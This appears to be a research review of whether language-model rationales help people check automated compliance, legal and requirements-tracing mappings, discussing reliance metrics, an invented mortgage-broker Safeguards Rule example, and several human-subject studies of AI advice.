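# Do model-generated rationales help people review automated compliance and legal mappings?

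## What is a reviewer deciding, and what counts as help?

Organisations that must comply with laws and standards record which of their rules, contracts and products fall under which legal requirement. Each entry is a mapping, which links a piece of text, such as a security policy, to the provision or category it falls under. Auditors use mappings to find requirements that a company has not addressed. Customs brokers make the same kind of link when they assign products to tariff headings, as do lawyers when they sort contract clauses by type.

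Language models now propose these links in bulk. A proposed link is a suggestion until a person accepts it, and the model often adds a rationale, a few sentences on why the link is right. A reviewer then accepts, edits or rejects the suggestion. The rationale might help by directing the reviewer to the words that show whether the link is right. It might also just make the suggestion more convincing, whether or not it is right, so that the reviewer accepts more suggestions with less checking.

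### One invented mapping

Consider a small mortgage broker in the United States. (The company, its policy and the model's output are invented; the law is real.) Mortgage brokers fall under the Safeguards Rule, a data-security regulation of the Federal Trade Commission. The text in force as of August 2026 is in eCFR's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2002), part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. The broker's policy manual contains this control, meaning a rule the company sets itself to reduce a risk:

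> Employees who connect to the company network from outside the office must sign in with a password and a code from a hardware token.

A language model links the control to section 314.4(c)(5) of the Safeguards Rule, marks the requirement as fully covered, and adds a rationale:

> The control requires a password and a hardware token, which are two different types of authentication factor. Section 314.4(c)(5) requires multi-factor authentication. The control therefore fully satisfies the provision.

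This reads well, but its last sentence is wrong. A reviewer who opens the provision will find that it requires multi-factor authentication "for any individual accessing any information system", while the control covers only employees, and only when they are outside the office. Under this control alone, a customer checking a loan application online can log in with just a password, and so can an employee in the office.

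Reading the provision isn't quite enough either. Section 314.2(j) defines an information system to include anything that connects to a system holding customer information, so the reviewer needs to know what the broker's network connects to, which isn't in either text. The provision also allows the company to use something other than multi-factor authentication if its Qualified Individual, the person in charge of its security programme, has approved equivalent or stronger access controls in writing. Somebody has to find out whether that approval exists.

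Without that approval, the suggestion overstates coverage, and the reviewer should change "fully" to "partly". *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines terms for these relationships. One text can be equal to another, be a subset or superset of it, overlap with it, or have no relationship to it. The broker's control is roughly a subset of the requirement, but the model treated the two as equal. Many existing mappings have no such label, and Scarfone and colleagues point out that their users still have to read both documents to work out how the texts relate. For this reason, some NIST publications print a short explanation beside each link, a practice that predates language models.

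The model could have gone wrong in other ways. It could have picked the wrong provision, for instance section 314.4(c)(3), which is about encryption. It could have missed an exception: section 314.6 frees companies that hold information on fewer than 5,000 consumers from several duties, including the written incident response plan, so a suggestion that flagged the lack of a plan as a breach would be wrong for a small enough broker. (That exemption doesn't extend to multi-factor authentication, so a rationale that used it to excuse the broker from tokens would be wrong too.)

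The model could also leave out a link, and here it arguably did, since the control also bears on section 314.4(c)(1), which is about limiting access to authorised users. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), which discusses lawyers' duty to check AI-assisted court filings in New York, calls such gaps errors of omission. Nothing in the output shows what is missing, so the only way to find it is to redo the work. This seems equally true of mapping, and it limits how much any rationale can help, because a link the model never proposed has no rationale.

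### A system that maps security alerts to controls

*ACE* (Ceesay, Sahay and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system of this type, the Automated Compliance Engine. It takes alerts from Suricata, an open-source program that watches network traffic for attacks, and links them to controls in NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security and privacy controls. The language model GPT-4.1 first writes a plain description of the suspected attack. ACE then searches the catalogue for the three controls closest in meaning to that description. GPT-4.1 ranks the three and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1 and "concise reasoning". ACE keeps the text of the retrieved controls with the ranking, then fills in fixed templates to write new detection rules and installs them.

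Someone reviewing ACE's output would have much the same job as the broker's reviewer, with two more sources of error to watch for. The search returns only three controls, so a relevant control ranked fourth or lower never appears. The search also relies on the model's description of the alert, so a poor description can cause errors in every later step.

Nobody reviewed the mappings in the published test, though. Ceesay and colleagues ran eight simulated attacks in a laboratory of two virtual machines and reported that ACE mapped 100% of the alerts with an average confidence of 0.87. The 100% means that every alert got some mapping. The 0.87 is the model's own score for its links, which Ceesay and colleagues acknowledge is only a proxy for mapping quality. They ask for expert ratings and human approval in future versions. *Towards the Development of an LLM-Based Methodology for Automated Security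 Profiling* (2026) outlines a workflow in which a language model drafts a security profile under Ukrainian cybersecurity rules and a group of experts adjusts the draft until they are willing to approve it.

### Rationales and other supporting text

Instead of a free-text rationale like the one in the broker's example, a system could show the reviewer a retrieved passage, such as the text of section 314.4(c)(5), without a verdict. This leaves the comparison to the reviewer, but an extract can still mislead if it is cut short. For example, one that ended before the word "unless" would hide the exception.

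A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. In the broker's case, section 314.4(c)(1) might appear in the trace as a possible match but not in the answer. That would be useful to know, but the reviewer would need the patience to find it. A two-sided rationale gives the case for and against the suggestion. Here it would mention that the control leaves out customers and office log-ins.

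People may treat explanations and evidence differently. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who made more use of an AI system's explanations in their decisions said they would rely on the system more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence said they would rely on it less. These correlations are small, and it could easily be that sceptical people go looking for evidence.

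A rationale in any format can be judged separately on correctness, grounding and faithfulness. It is correct if its statements are true and its conclusion follows from them. It is grounded if the source text it cites supports its claims. It is faithful if it describes what actually led the model to its answer.

The broker's rationale is grounded except for its last sentence, because nothing in the provision supports "fully". A completely grounded rationale can still be incorrect, for example if it quotes a version of the rule that the agency has since amended. A rationale can also be correct and grounded without being faithful. The model may have made the link because "token" and "multi-factor" often occur together, then composed a sound legal argument afterwards.

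A reviewer with the regulation open can check whether a rationale is grounded, but reading it won't reveal whether it is faithful. For a single decision this probably matters less than it sounds, because a sound argument stays sound however the model came by it. It matters more for a reviewer who hopes to learn from rationales where the model is likely to fail next. (The literature uses these words loosely. ACE scored a perfect 1.0 on "faithfulness", but the score comes from a testing tool in which a language model grades the output against the retrieved text, which is closer to being grounded.)

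A right suggestion can also come with a wrong rationale. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on when people follow AI advice, describes this mismatch as something to measure separately. Reviewers may easily miss it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people scrutinised an AI's reasoning less when they agreed with its conclusion. If the company files the rationale with the mapping, the bad reason stays in the record, where an auditor could find it.

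### Counting a reviewer's errors

To count errors, treat each suggestion as simply right or wrong as it stands, and count an edit that repairs a wrong suggestion as a rejection. This is a simplification. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that language models' outputs can be partly correct, and the broker's suggestion is a case of exactly that. With the simplification, there are four possible outcomes:

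| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion is right | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| Suggestion is wrong | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong suggestions the reviewer accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct suggestions the reviewer rejects.

Over-reliance means accepting wrong suggestions that adequate checking would have caught, so it is narrower than false acceptance. A reviewer who accepts the broker's "fully" without opening the regulation is over-relying. A reviewer who reads everything but works from an incorrect company inventory may accept a wrong suggestion without over-relying. Under-reliance means rejecting right suggestions that the same checking would have confirmed.

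Suppose a model produces 1,000 suggestions, of which 900 are right. Reviewer A accepts all of them. Reviewer B rejects 70 of the 100 wrong ones and 45 of the 900 right ones. Reviewer C rejects as many suggestions as B but picks them at random, so C's figures are averages.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 100% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| False acceptance rate | 100% | 30% | 88.5% |
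| False rejection rate | 0% | 5% | 11.5% |
| Accuracy of decisions | 90% | 92.5% | 80.8% |
| Wrong mappings in the record | 100 | 30 | about 89 |

A and B differ by only 2.5 percentage points in accuracy, though A accepts more than three times as many wrong mappings. The acceptance rate doesn't distinguish B from C, who reads nothing. Only B shows discrimination, the ability to separate right suggestions from wrong ones. A crude measure of discrimination is the share of right suggestions a reviewer accepts minus the share of wrong suggestions they accept. It is 65 points for B (95% minus 30%) and zero for both A and C.

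Suppose the company turns on rationales and B becomes readier to accept suggestions. B now rejects only 40 of the wrong suggestions, but also only 9 of the right ones. Accuracy rises from 92.5% to 93.1%, yet the number of wrong mappings in the record doubles from 30 to 60. Right suggestions are nine times as common as wrong ones, so accuracy mostly reflects how the reviewer treats the right ones. B makes 36 fewer false rejections but 30 more false acceptances, which is worse overall if a wrong mapping does more than 1.2 times as much harm as a false rejection. In compliance work it usually should, since a wrong mapping can hide a legal duty that nobody is meeting, while a false rejection mostly causes some rework.

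### Published measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers who study advice from AI systems call the desired behaviour appropriate reliance: following the advice when it is right and not when it is wrong. The most common way to measure it in recent work comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They object to simply counting how often people end up agreeing with right and wrong advice, because somebody who agrees may have held the same view already. So they ask participants to decide alone first, then show the advice, then let them revise. This gives two numbers, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

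$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person was wrong, the advice was right, and the person switched}}{\text{all cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person was right, the advice was wrong, and the person held firm}}{\text{all cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong}}$$

Both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. Schemmer and colleagues tested them with 200 people from an online panel who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. Highlighting raised RAIR from 29.59% to 38.87%, which was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and left RSR about where it was (71.87% against 69.45%). People corrected more of their own mistakes with the AI's help but got no better at resisting the AI's mistakes. The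 study is weak direct evidence about legal mapping because the participants weren't specialists, the task had no source text to consult, and highlighted words are not a written argument.

RAIR and RSR also leave out every case where the person's first answer matched the advice, including those where both were wrong. In a compliance record, those are still wrong mappings. Raees and Papangelis tabulate all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. The case where all three are wrong counts as over-reliance under the older definition but is not counted under Schemmer's. The method also takes a lot of reviewer time, because reviewers must first map each control unaided, which is the work the model was supposed to save. It therefore suits experiments better than daily operations, and the false acceptance rate is still needed alongside it.

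Results for wrong suggestions should be reported separately, because an overall gain can hide a lack of improvement on them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from a system that combines several types of input. Adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in the other. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

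*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formally separates two ways a person can lose performance when using AI advice. It compares the person with an ideal decision-maker, and with an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the person does. The performance gap between the two ideals is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The remaining gap between the constrained ideal and the person is discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

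We can roughly split Reviewer B's shortfall into two parts by assuming that an ideal reviewer makes no errors. B accepts 885 suggestions. An ideal reviewer who had to accept exactly 885 would accept only right ones but reject 15 other right ones, for an accuracy of 98.5%. B's accuracy is 92.5%. So of B's 7.5-point shortfall, 1.5 points come from accepting slightly too few suggestions and 6 from choosing the wrong ones to accept.

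Guo and colleagues also say in a footnote that explanations derive from the case and the AI's recommendation, so they cannot change the decision of a perfectly rational person who already has both. This is a little too strong for language models, whose rationales can bring in knowledge that isn't in the reviewer's papers. But it suggests that a rationale can help a reviewer who has the source text mostly by saving attention, for instance by leading them to the words "any individual" faster than they would find them unaided.

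### Acceptance, speed and trust

A company can most easily collect the acceptance rate, the time per suggestion and a survey of how much reviewers trust the tool. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists the research equivalent of the acceptance rate, the agreement fraction, which is the share of decisions that match the system's. The measure doesn't account for whether the system was right. Speed has the same defect, since Reviewer A would be the fastest.

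Trust is an even less direct measure of help than reliance, because it is an attitude rather than a behaviour. A reviewer can distrust a tool and still accept its suggestions because a deadline is close. In the hotel-review experiment, RAIR was nine points higher with highlighting, but trust was almost the same (4.40 out of 7 with highlighting and 4.45 without). In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, how much people said they would rely on the system accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with it. Williams observes that the New York rules on AI in court filings hardly mention trust, since law regulates conduct.

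A rationale that persuades reviewers without informing them could improve acceptance rate, speed and stated trust, so these measures alone cannot show that a rationale helps. To show that, someone has to identify the wrong suggestions, at least in a sample, and count how many of them the reviewers accepted.

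## How well do people vet suggested mappings without a rationale?

Software engineers were reviewing machine-suggested mappings long before language models could give reasons for them. In requirements tracing, an analyst records which parts of a software project belong together, such as which test checks which requirement. Some regulations and software standards require these records. Like a compliance reviewer, the analyst compares two short texts and decides whether one addresses the other. From the early 2000s, tools suggested links by comparing the words in the two texts. They showed the analyst both texts but gave no reasons, so studies of their users show how well people vet suggestions without a rationale, except for a later experiment that added explanations.

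At first, researchers mostly worked on the tools. Hayes and Dekhtyar (2005) called for studies of what analysts do with the tools' output. Their own trial had only four analysts, but it gave tentative evidence that more accurate suggestions might not lead to more accurate final records.

### An experiment with 84 students

Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues (2011), in *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing*, tested how well 84 software engineering students at two American universities vetted suggested links. Each student received a matrix of suggested links between 32 requirements and 17 tests for a small program that formats Java code. The researchers had agreed that 23 of the 544 possible links were true. They deliberately gave some students mostly right links and others mostly wrong ones. The students had about an hour to remove wrong links and add missing ones.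 Thirty-eight worked on paper and 46 used tracing software.

The experiment scored each matrix on precision, the share of its links that are true, and recall, the share of the 23 true links that it contains. The F2 score combines the two and gives more weight to recall:

$$F_2 = \frac{5}{\frac{4}{\text{recall}} + \frac{1}{\text{precision}}}$$

A matrix of 35 links, 7 of them true, has a precision of 20%, a recall of 30.4% and an F2 score, which weights recall more heavily than precision, of 27.6%. Tracing researchers favour recall because they assume that analysts are better at removing wrong links than at finding missing ones, as Niu, Wang and Gupta (2016) explain in *Gray Links in the Use of Requirements Traceability*.

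The table shows the average results, with 50% as the line between low and high. Starting F2 is the final score minus the change.

| Starting matrix | Students | Starting F2 | Final F2 | Change in F2 | Change in precision | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision, low recall | 10 | 28.8 | 64.3 | +35.5 | +38.1 | +33.8 |
| Low precision, high recall | 26 | 51.4 | 57.7 | +6.3 | +21.0 | −11.1 |
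| High precision, low recall | 14 | 40.0 | 51.1 | +11.1 | −14.5 | +23.8 |
| High precision, high recall | 34 | 72.1 | 65.1 | −7.0 | −2.5 | −7.4 |

No student recovered the true matrix, although each of the 23 links was found by at least one student. Students who started with the worst matrices improved them by 35.5 points, while those who started with the best made theirs 7 points worse.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic, so it doesn't establish that good suggestions make people review badly. A student who starts at 29 can gain up to 71 points, while one who starts at 72 can gain at most 28. If everyone finishes around 60 wherever they start, low starters must also gain and high starters must lose. This resembles regression to the mean, but in the textbook version extreme scores are partly luck, and here the researchers set the starting scores on purpose. The final scores are more informative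 than the changes. They did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.109), which suggests that the students' own judgement mattered more than the matrix they started from.

A ceiling can't explain why the best matrices got worse, since the students could have kept their 72 points by changing nothing. But the students needn't have been careless. Suppose a reviewer rejects 60% of wrong links and 20% of right ones, and never adds any. Starting with 20 true links and 5 false ones, this reviewer keeps 16 true and 2 false, and F2 falls from 85 to 73. Starting with 20 true and 60 false, the reviewer keeps 16 true and 24 false, and F2 rises from 58 to 61. The reviewer distinguishes right links from wrong ones equally well in both cases, but the better matrix has so few wrong links that removing some of them doesn't make up for the right links lost. Someone reviewing the output of a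 language model that is usually right is in much the same position as the reviewer of the better matrix.

### Effort and experience

After the task, the students rated how much effort they put into validating the suggested links. The 14 who gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 lost 24 points of recall on average, while the 62 who gave lower ratings gained 5. The heavy validators spent nearly all their time judging suggestions, and the extra checking led them to reject more links, including many true ones, without making them better at telling true links from false ones.

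This result is less certain than it looks. The ratings are self-reported, and most of the 14 started with high recall, so their recall had more room to fall. Dekhtyar and colleagues adjusted for the starting matrix and still found an effect of effort on final recall (p = 0.023). But they tested 11 characteristics of the students and their work, including effort, and one result at that level among 11 could easily be chance.

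None of the other ten factors made a significant difference, including software engineering experience, previous tracing experience, year of study, confidence, and whether the student worked on paper or with software. But the experiment was a weak test of whether expertise matters in compliance review, because the participants were all students, many had no tracing experience, and the differences in experience between them were small. They also received extra credit regardless of the quality of their work, and everyone worked on the same small student project.

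In follow-up work, Dekhtyar and colleagues found that many students had confirmed false links, often the same ones. If a company's reviewers also tend to accept the same false links, a second reviewer will catch fewer of the first one's mistakes than you would expect from their individual error rates.

### What later tracing studies found

In *Improving Traceability Recovery Techniques Through the Study of Tracing Methods*, Kong (2012) recorded every click of 13 students working on the same Java project. Students with similar overall scores can make quite different mistakes. One student began with 28 links, 20 of them true, and submitted 15, 14 of them true. Precision rose from 71% to 93%, but recall fell from 87% to 61%. Another began with 18 links, 16 of them true, and submitted 33, only 12 of them true.

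Kong also concluded that quick decisions tended to be right, while students who struggled with a link often got it wrong. Chitre, Hayes and Dekhtyar (2018), in *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?*, built on this with pop-up warnings for students who were taking unusually long or reversing an earlier decision. The evidence for discouraging slow decisions is thin. In Kong's logs, decisions about true links that took 30 seconds or longer were still right about 75% of the time. Slow decisions also tend to be about harder links, so hurrying people wouldn't necessarily help.

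The pilot test of the warnings is inconclusive. Nine students with warnings reached an average F2 of 0.329, compared with 0.262 for five students without them. But the groups started out equal in size, and far more students without warnings failed to finish. Chitre and colleagues had collected more than 80 further logs but were still analysing them.

A larger study in Kong's dissertation, also published as Kong, Hayes and colleagues (2012), *Process improvement for traceability*, comes closer to measuring reviewers' errors directly. It used data from 44 students at three universities. Each student worked on one of two bigger projects, a set of web-archiving tools or a control system for drones. The starting lists contained every true link, but only 3.6% of the suggestions were true in one project and 1.8% in the other.

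On average, the students looked at 79% of the true links and accepted 77% of those, for a recall of 61%. They also looked at nearly five times as many false links as true ones, and 46% of the links they submitted were wrong. These figures imply that they accepted very roughly one in seven of the false links they looked at. They judged the links fairly well, but they saw so many false ones that even this error rate produced many wrong submissions. A language model should produce a far smaller share of wrong suggestions. However, its wrong suggestions are probably more plausible than those from a tool that matches words, so reviewers may well accept more than one in seven of them.

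Experience had a more visible effect here, but not a clearly beneficial one. In the web-archiving project, graduate students, some of whom had full-time jobs in industry, had higher precision than undergraduates (63% vs. 46%) but lower recall (56% vs. 65%). The graduate students seem to have used a stricter standard for what counts as a link. In the drone project, the two groups did not differ significantly.

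In *Vetting automatically generated trace links*, Maro, Steghöfer and colleagues (2018) interviewed ten practitioners, who wanted to see information from the linked texts, from the model of how the project's documents relate, and from the algorithm that suggested the link. In a follow-up experiment with 33 participants, the content of the linked texts was more useful than information about their context. This fits the broker's case, where the wording of the regulation exposed the error.

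### When experts disagree about the right answer

All these scores depend on an answer key, but Niu and colleagues questioned whether a single key can exist. They asked groups of participants to judge which pieces of code implemented one requirement of a medical-records application. One group had to modify the requirement afterwards, and another had to reuse it in a different system. The groups voted about 20% of the links true for one of these tasks but not for the other.

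Something similar could happen with the broker's mapping. The link to section 314.4(c)(5) is fine as an index entry that helps an auditor find the company's sign-in policy, but it is wrong as evidence that the company meets the requirement. A reviewer who doesn't know the mapping's purpose can't tell which standard to apply.

Lawyers also disagree when the purpose is fixed. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models judge compliance with the European Union's AI Act. The researchers used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems, such as tools for credit scoring and exam proctoring. Each excerpt concerned one article of the Act, and the researchers steered two thirds of them towards some breach. Six people with legal training (law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers, all specialising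 in regulation) attended a training session before scoring. Each excerpt went to three of them, who rated the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and gave written reasons.

Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. The worst disagreement was over an excerpt about risk management for a credit-scoring system, which received scores of 1, 5 and 5.

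Much of the disagreement came from two people, one who leaned about 0.9 points towards non-compliance and one who leaned 0.6 points the other way. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. Like Kong's graduates and undergraduates, they may have read the texts much as their colleagues did but set a different threshold for compliance. The annotators could mark excerpts they found difficult to score, but few did. So a company probably can't rely on its reviewers to flag the suggestions that need a second opinion.

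Training and agreed rules probably reduce such disagreement. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), four upper-year law students needed weeks of practice, with weekly checks of their agreement, before they could consistently sort paragraphs of US Supreme Court opinions by style of legal reasoning. In *Mining Legal Arguments in Court Decisions* (2022), six law students labelled arguments in judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Their first-round agreement was in the 0.70s on a version of the same measure. The team then discussed the disagreements and revised the guidelines. Reviewers who map controls to a new law have less guidance. When Marino and colleagues collected their scores, no court had interpreted the AI Act and its technical standards were unfinished.

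Mistakes in the reference labels limit how precisely anyone can measure a reviewer's errors. If a test contains 100 suggestions marked wrong, but 20 of them are actually right, a flawless reviewer would accept those 20 and be assigned a false acceptance rate of 20%. AIReg-Bench uses the median of the three scores as its reference. For the excerpt scored 1, 5 and 5, that reference is 5, so a reviewer who agreed with the dissenter would be counted as wrong even if the dissenter was right.

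### Labels from language models, without reasons

The tracing tools predate language models, whose suggestions are usually better and may be harder for reviewers to reject. *Can GPT Alleviate the Burden of Annotation?* (Gray, Savelka and colleagues, 2023) tested language model suggestions on a legal task. Two second-year law students labelled sentences from 100 US court opinions about police stops of drivers suspected of carrying drugs. They marked any sentence describing one of 18 factors that bear on whether the police had reasonable suspicion, such as nervous behaviour or unusual travel plans. For half of the opinions, the students saw a label from GPT-4 or the older GPT-3.5 under each sentence and had to confirm or change the label without being given a reason for it.

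Seeing GPT-4's labels made little difference to the quality of the students' work overall. A legal expert labelled 60 of the opinions as a reference, and the students agreed with the expert on 90.1% of sentences when they had seen the model's labels and 91.3% when they hadn't. High agreement is easy because about 90% of sentences contain no factor, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was also nearly the same, at 0.569 with the labels and 0.565 without.

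Gray and colleagues conclude that the students did not over-rely on the models, since blind acceptance would have produced almost perfect agreement between students and models. But the suggestions could still have swayed some of the students' decisions. GPT-4 agreed with the expert on 80% of sentences and with the students on 86%, and the students agreed with the expert on 90.1%. Together, these figures imply that the students accepted roughly 30% to 40% of GPT-4's wrong labels. This estimate is crude because the figures come from partly different sets of opinions. The students might also have made some of the same mistakes unaided.

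Suggestions influenced people much more in an experiment with online crowdworkers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowdworkers to tag quotes from community conversations. In the main part, workers chose from 20 themes to tag 200 quotes from New Yorkers discussing COVID-19 and vaccination, with five workers on each quote. When workers couldn't see GPT-4's tags, a majority of the five chose 40% of the tags GPT-4 had picked. When they could, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented the tags. The figure stayed in that range when the screen disclosed that the tags came from an AI system.

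The suggestions also changed what workers found in the conversations. Most unaided workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 quotes, while most workers who had seen GPT-4's tags found it in 19. Because the themes are open to interpretation, some of the extra tags may mark things that unaided workers overlooked, and we can't tell from the study how many were errors. Workers who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers.

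Neither study measured a time saving. The law students said the labels sped them up, especially at the beginning, but Gray and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. *Are Manual Annotations Necessary for Statutory Interpretations Retrieval?* (Smywiński-Pohl, Libal and colleagues, 2025) cites Gray and colleagues' study as showing a gain in efficiency, which is more than that study established. The crowdworkers took longer with GPT-4's tags, at 66 to 79 seconds per quote against 54 without, though part of the difference may come from an extra question that asked them to rate the suggestions.

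The crowdworkers shifted much more than the law students. The law students had three training sessions, detailed definitions and instructions to read every sentence, while the crowdworkers had brief instructions and vaguer categories. It seems likely that people rely more on a suggestion when they have little basis for their own answer, but the two studies differ in too many ways to prove it. Schroeder and colleagues did not test experts and leave open whether experts would resist better. A trained compliance reviewer with the regulation open is more like the law students, but a reviewer facing a new law with no guidance may be closer to the crowdworkers.

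The shift also distorts later tests of the model. GPT-4's average F1 (like F2, but with equal weight on precision and recall) was 0.47 when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against the unaided workers' tags, but 0.79 when they scored the same output against the tags of workers who had seen its suggestions. A company would get a similarly inflated score if it tested its model against mappings that its reviewers approved after seeing the model's suggestions.

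Experiments on rationales need a comparison group that sees the suggestion without a rationale. If the comparison group sees no suggestion at all, researchers may attribute to the rationale an effect that the suggestion alone would have caused.

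## Do rationales help reviewers who cannot check the answer?

Sometimes a reviewer has little besides the rationale to judge a suggestion by. The company may not have bought a licence for the standard, the law may be in a language the reviewer can't read, or there may be no time to open the source text. Rationales can then help the reviewer tell right suggestions from wrong ones only if those for wrong suggestions tend to look worse in a way the reviewer can notice. If rationales for right and wrong suggestions look equally good, the reviewer may accept more suggestions but will get no better at choosing which to accept.

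In 2021, before today's chatbots, Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendations, whether or not the AI was right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) cite this result in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, but point out that the older research mostly dealt with structured explanations, such as scores for how much each feature mattered. A fluent paragraph might persuade people more than a set of scores, but it might also contain more that a reader can test.

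### Problems too hard for the participants

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an argument but couldn't work out the answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates online and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment, on top of a $3 fee.

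The study had five groups of about 25 people. One group saw only the problem and R1's answer. Another also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace, written by a second model. The fourth saw a one-sided rationale. The model DeepSeek V3 wrote it afterwards, with instructions to explain why R1's answer was correct, even when it wasn't. The last saw a two-sided rationale, in which V3 gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

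| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% |
| Two-sided rationale | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

The second column of figures is the false acceptance rate, and the difference between the first two is the crude measure of discrimination from the broker example. (The paper's tables disagree with one another by up to 1.4 points on accuracy and on right answers accepted. These figures are the set that fits together.)

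In Palod and colleagues' study, all four groups that had something to read besides the answer were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the group that saw only the answer. Reasoning traces helped as much as two-sided rationales. Compared with the answer alone, one-sided rationales raised acceptance of right answers by almost 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided rationales are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided rationales help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

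The two-sided group and the summary group both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group, though the summary group did so by smaller margins. The paper describes only the two-sided group as doing both. The two-sided group did have the lowest false acceptance rate, but its participants still accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers after reading a case against each one.

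These results are tentative because the groups are small, and each made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. False acceptance rose 4 points with one-sided rationales, but a rough calculation that treats every judgment as independent gives a range from a 10-point fall to an 18-point rise. The rise in acceptance of right answers is just statistically significant on the same calculation (p = 0.04), but it would look less certain if the calculation accounted for each person making several judgments.

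Palod and colleagues did not test whether a one-sided rationale or a trace persuades people more than a bare answer does, because their regressions compare every other group only with the two-sided group. Two results about participants' judgments were significant. The answer-only group was less accurate than the two-sided group (p = 0.032), and the one-sided group accepted more wrong answers than the two-sided group (p = 0.017). However, the paper's simpler interval estimates for both differences include zero. The difference in false acceptance between two-sided rationales and no rationale was not significant in any analysis (p = 0.156 in the regression).

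### Why "false trust" was highest with no rationale

The paper's main measure is what it calls false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{wrong answers accepted} + \text{right answers accepted}}$$

In a compliance setting, false trust would be the share of wrong mappings in the finished record, which is different from the false acceptance rate.

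False trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer. It was 43.9% with one-sided rationales, 43.6% with summaries, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided rationales. However, the paper's introduction states that traces and one-sided rationales significantly increased false trust.

Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure to the participants' limited knowledge, and the arithmetic is consistent with that. Half of the answers were wrong, so if someone accepted answers by tossing a coin, about half of those they accepted would be wrong, a false trust of 50%. People who saw only the answer were close to that, since they accepted 54% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones. With a one-sided rationale, people accepted slightly more wrong answers but many more right ones, so false trust fell even though the number of accepted errors rose.

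It also depends heavily on how often the model is right. Suppose a mapping tool is right 90% of the time and its reviewers accept right and wrong suggestions at the same rates as these participants. False trust would be about 9% without a rationale and 8% with a one-sided one. Per 1,000 suggestions, reviewers with one-sided rationales would accept about 4 more wrong mappings than reviewers without rationales, but reject 122 fewer correct ones. With two-sided rationales, reviewers would accept 7 fewer wrong mappings than with reasoning traces but reject 66 more correct ones, so two-sided rationales would be better only if accepting a wrong mapping did more than about nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

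These are illustrations rather than predictions, since reviewers who know that a tool is usually right will probably accept more of its output.

### How much the reader already knows

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. When they said they didn't, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly without a rationale, slightly worse than guessing. One-sided rationales, which argue for the answer, raised this to 51.2%, about the same as guessing. Accuracy was a little higher with two-sided rationales (56.7%), summaries (57.0%) and traces (58.9%).

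When people said they already knew the solution, the pattern reversed. They judged 80.0% of answers correctly with no rationale and 61.5% with a two-sided one. The two-sided figure seems to rest on only about 13 judgments, so it is weak evidence that arguments confuse people who would otherwise have been right.

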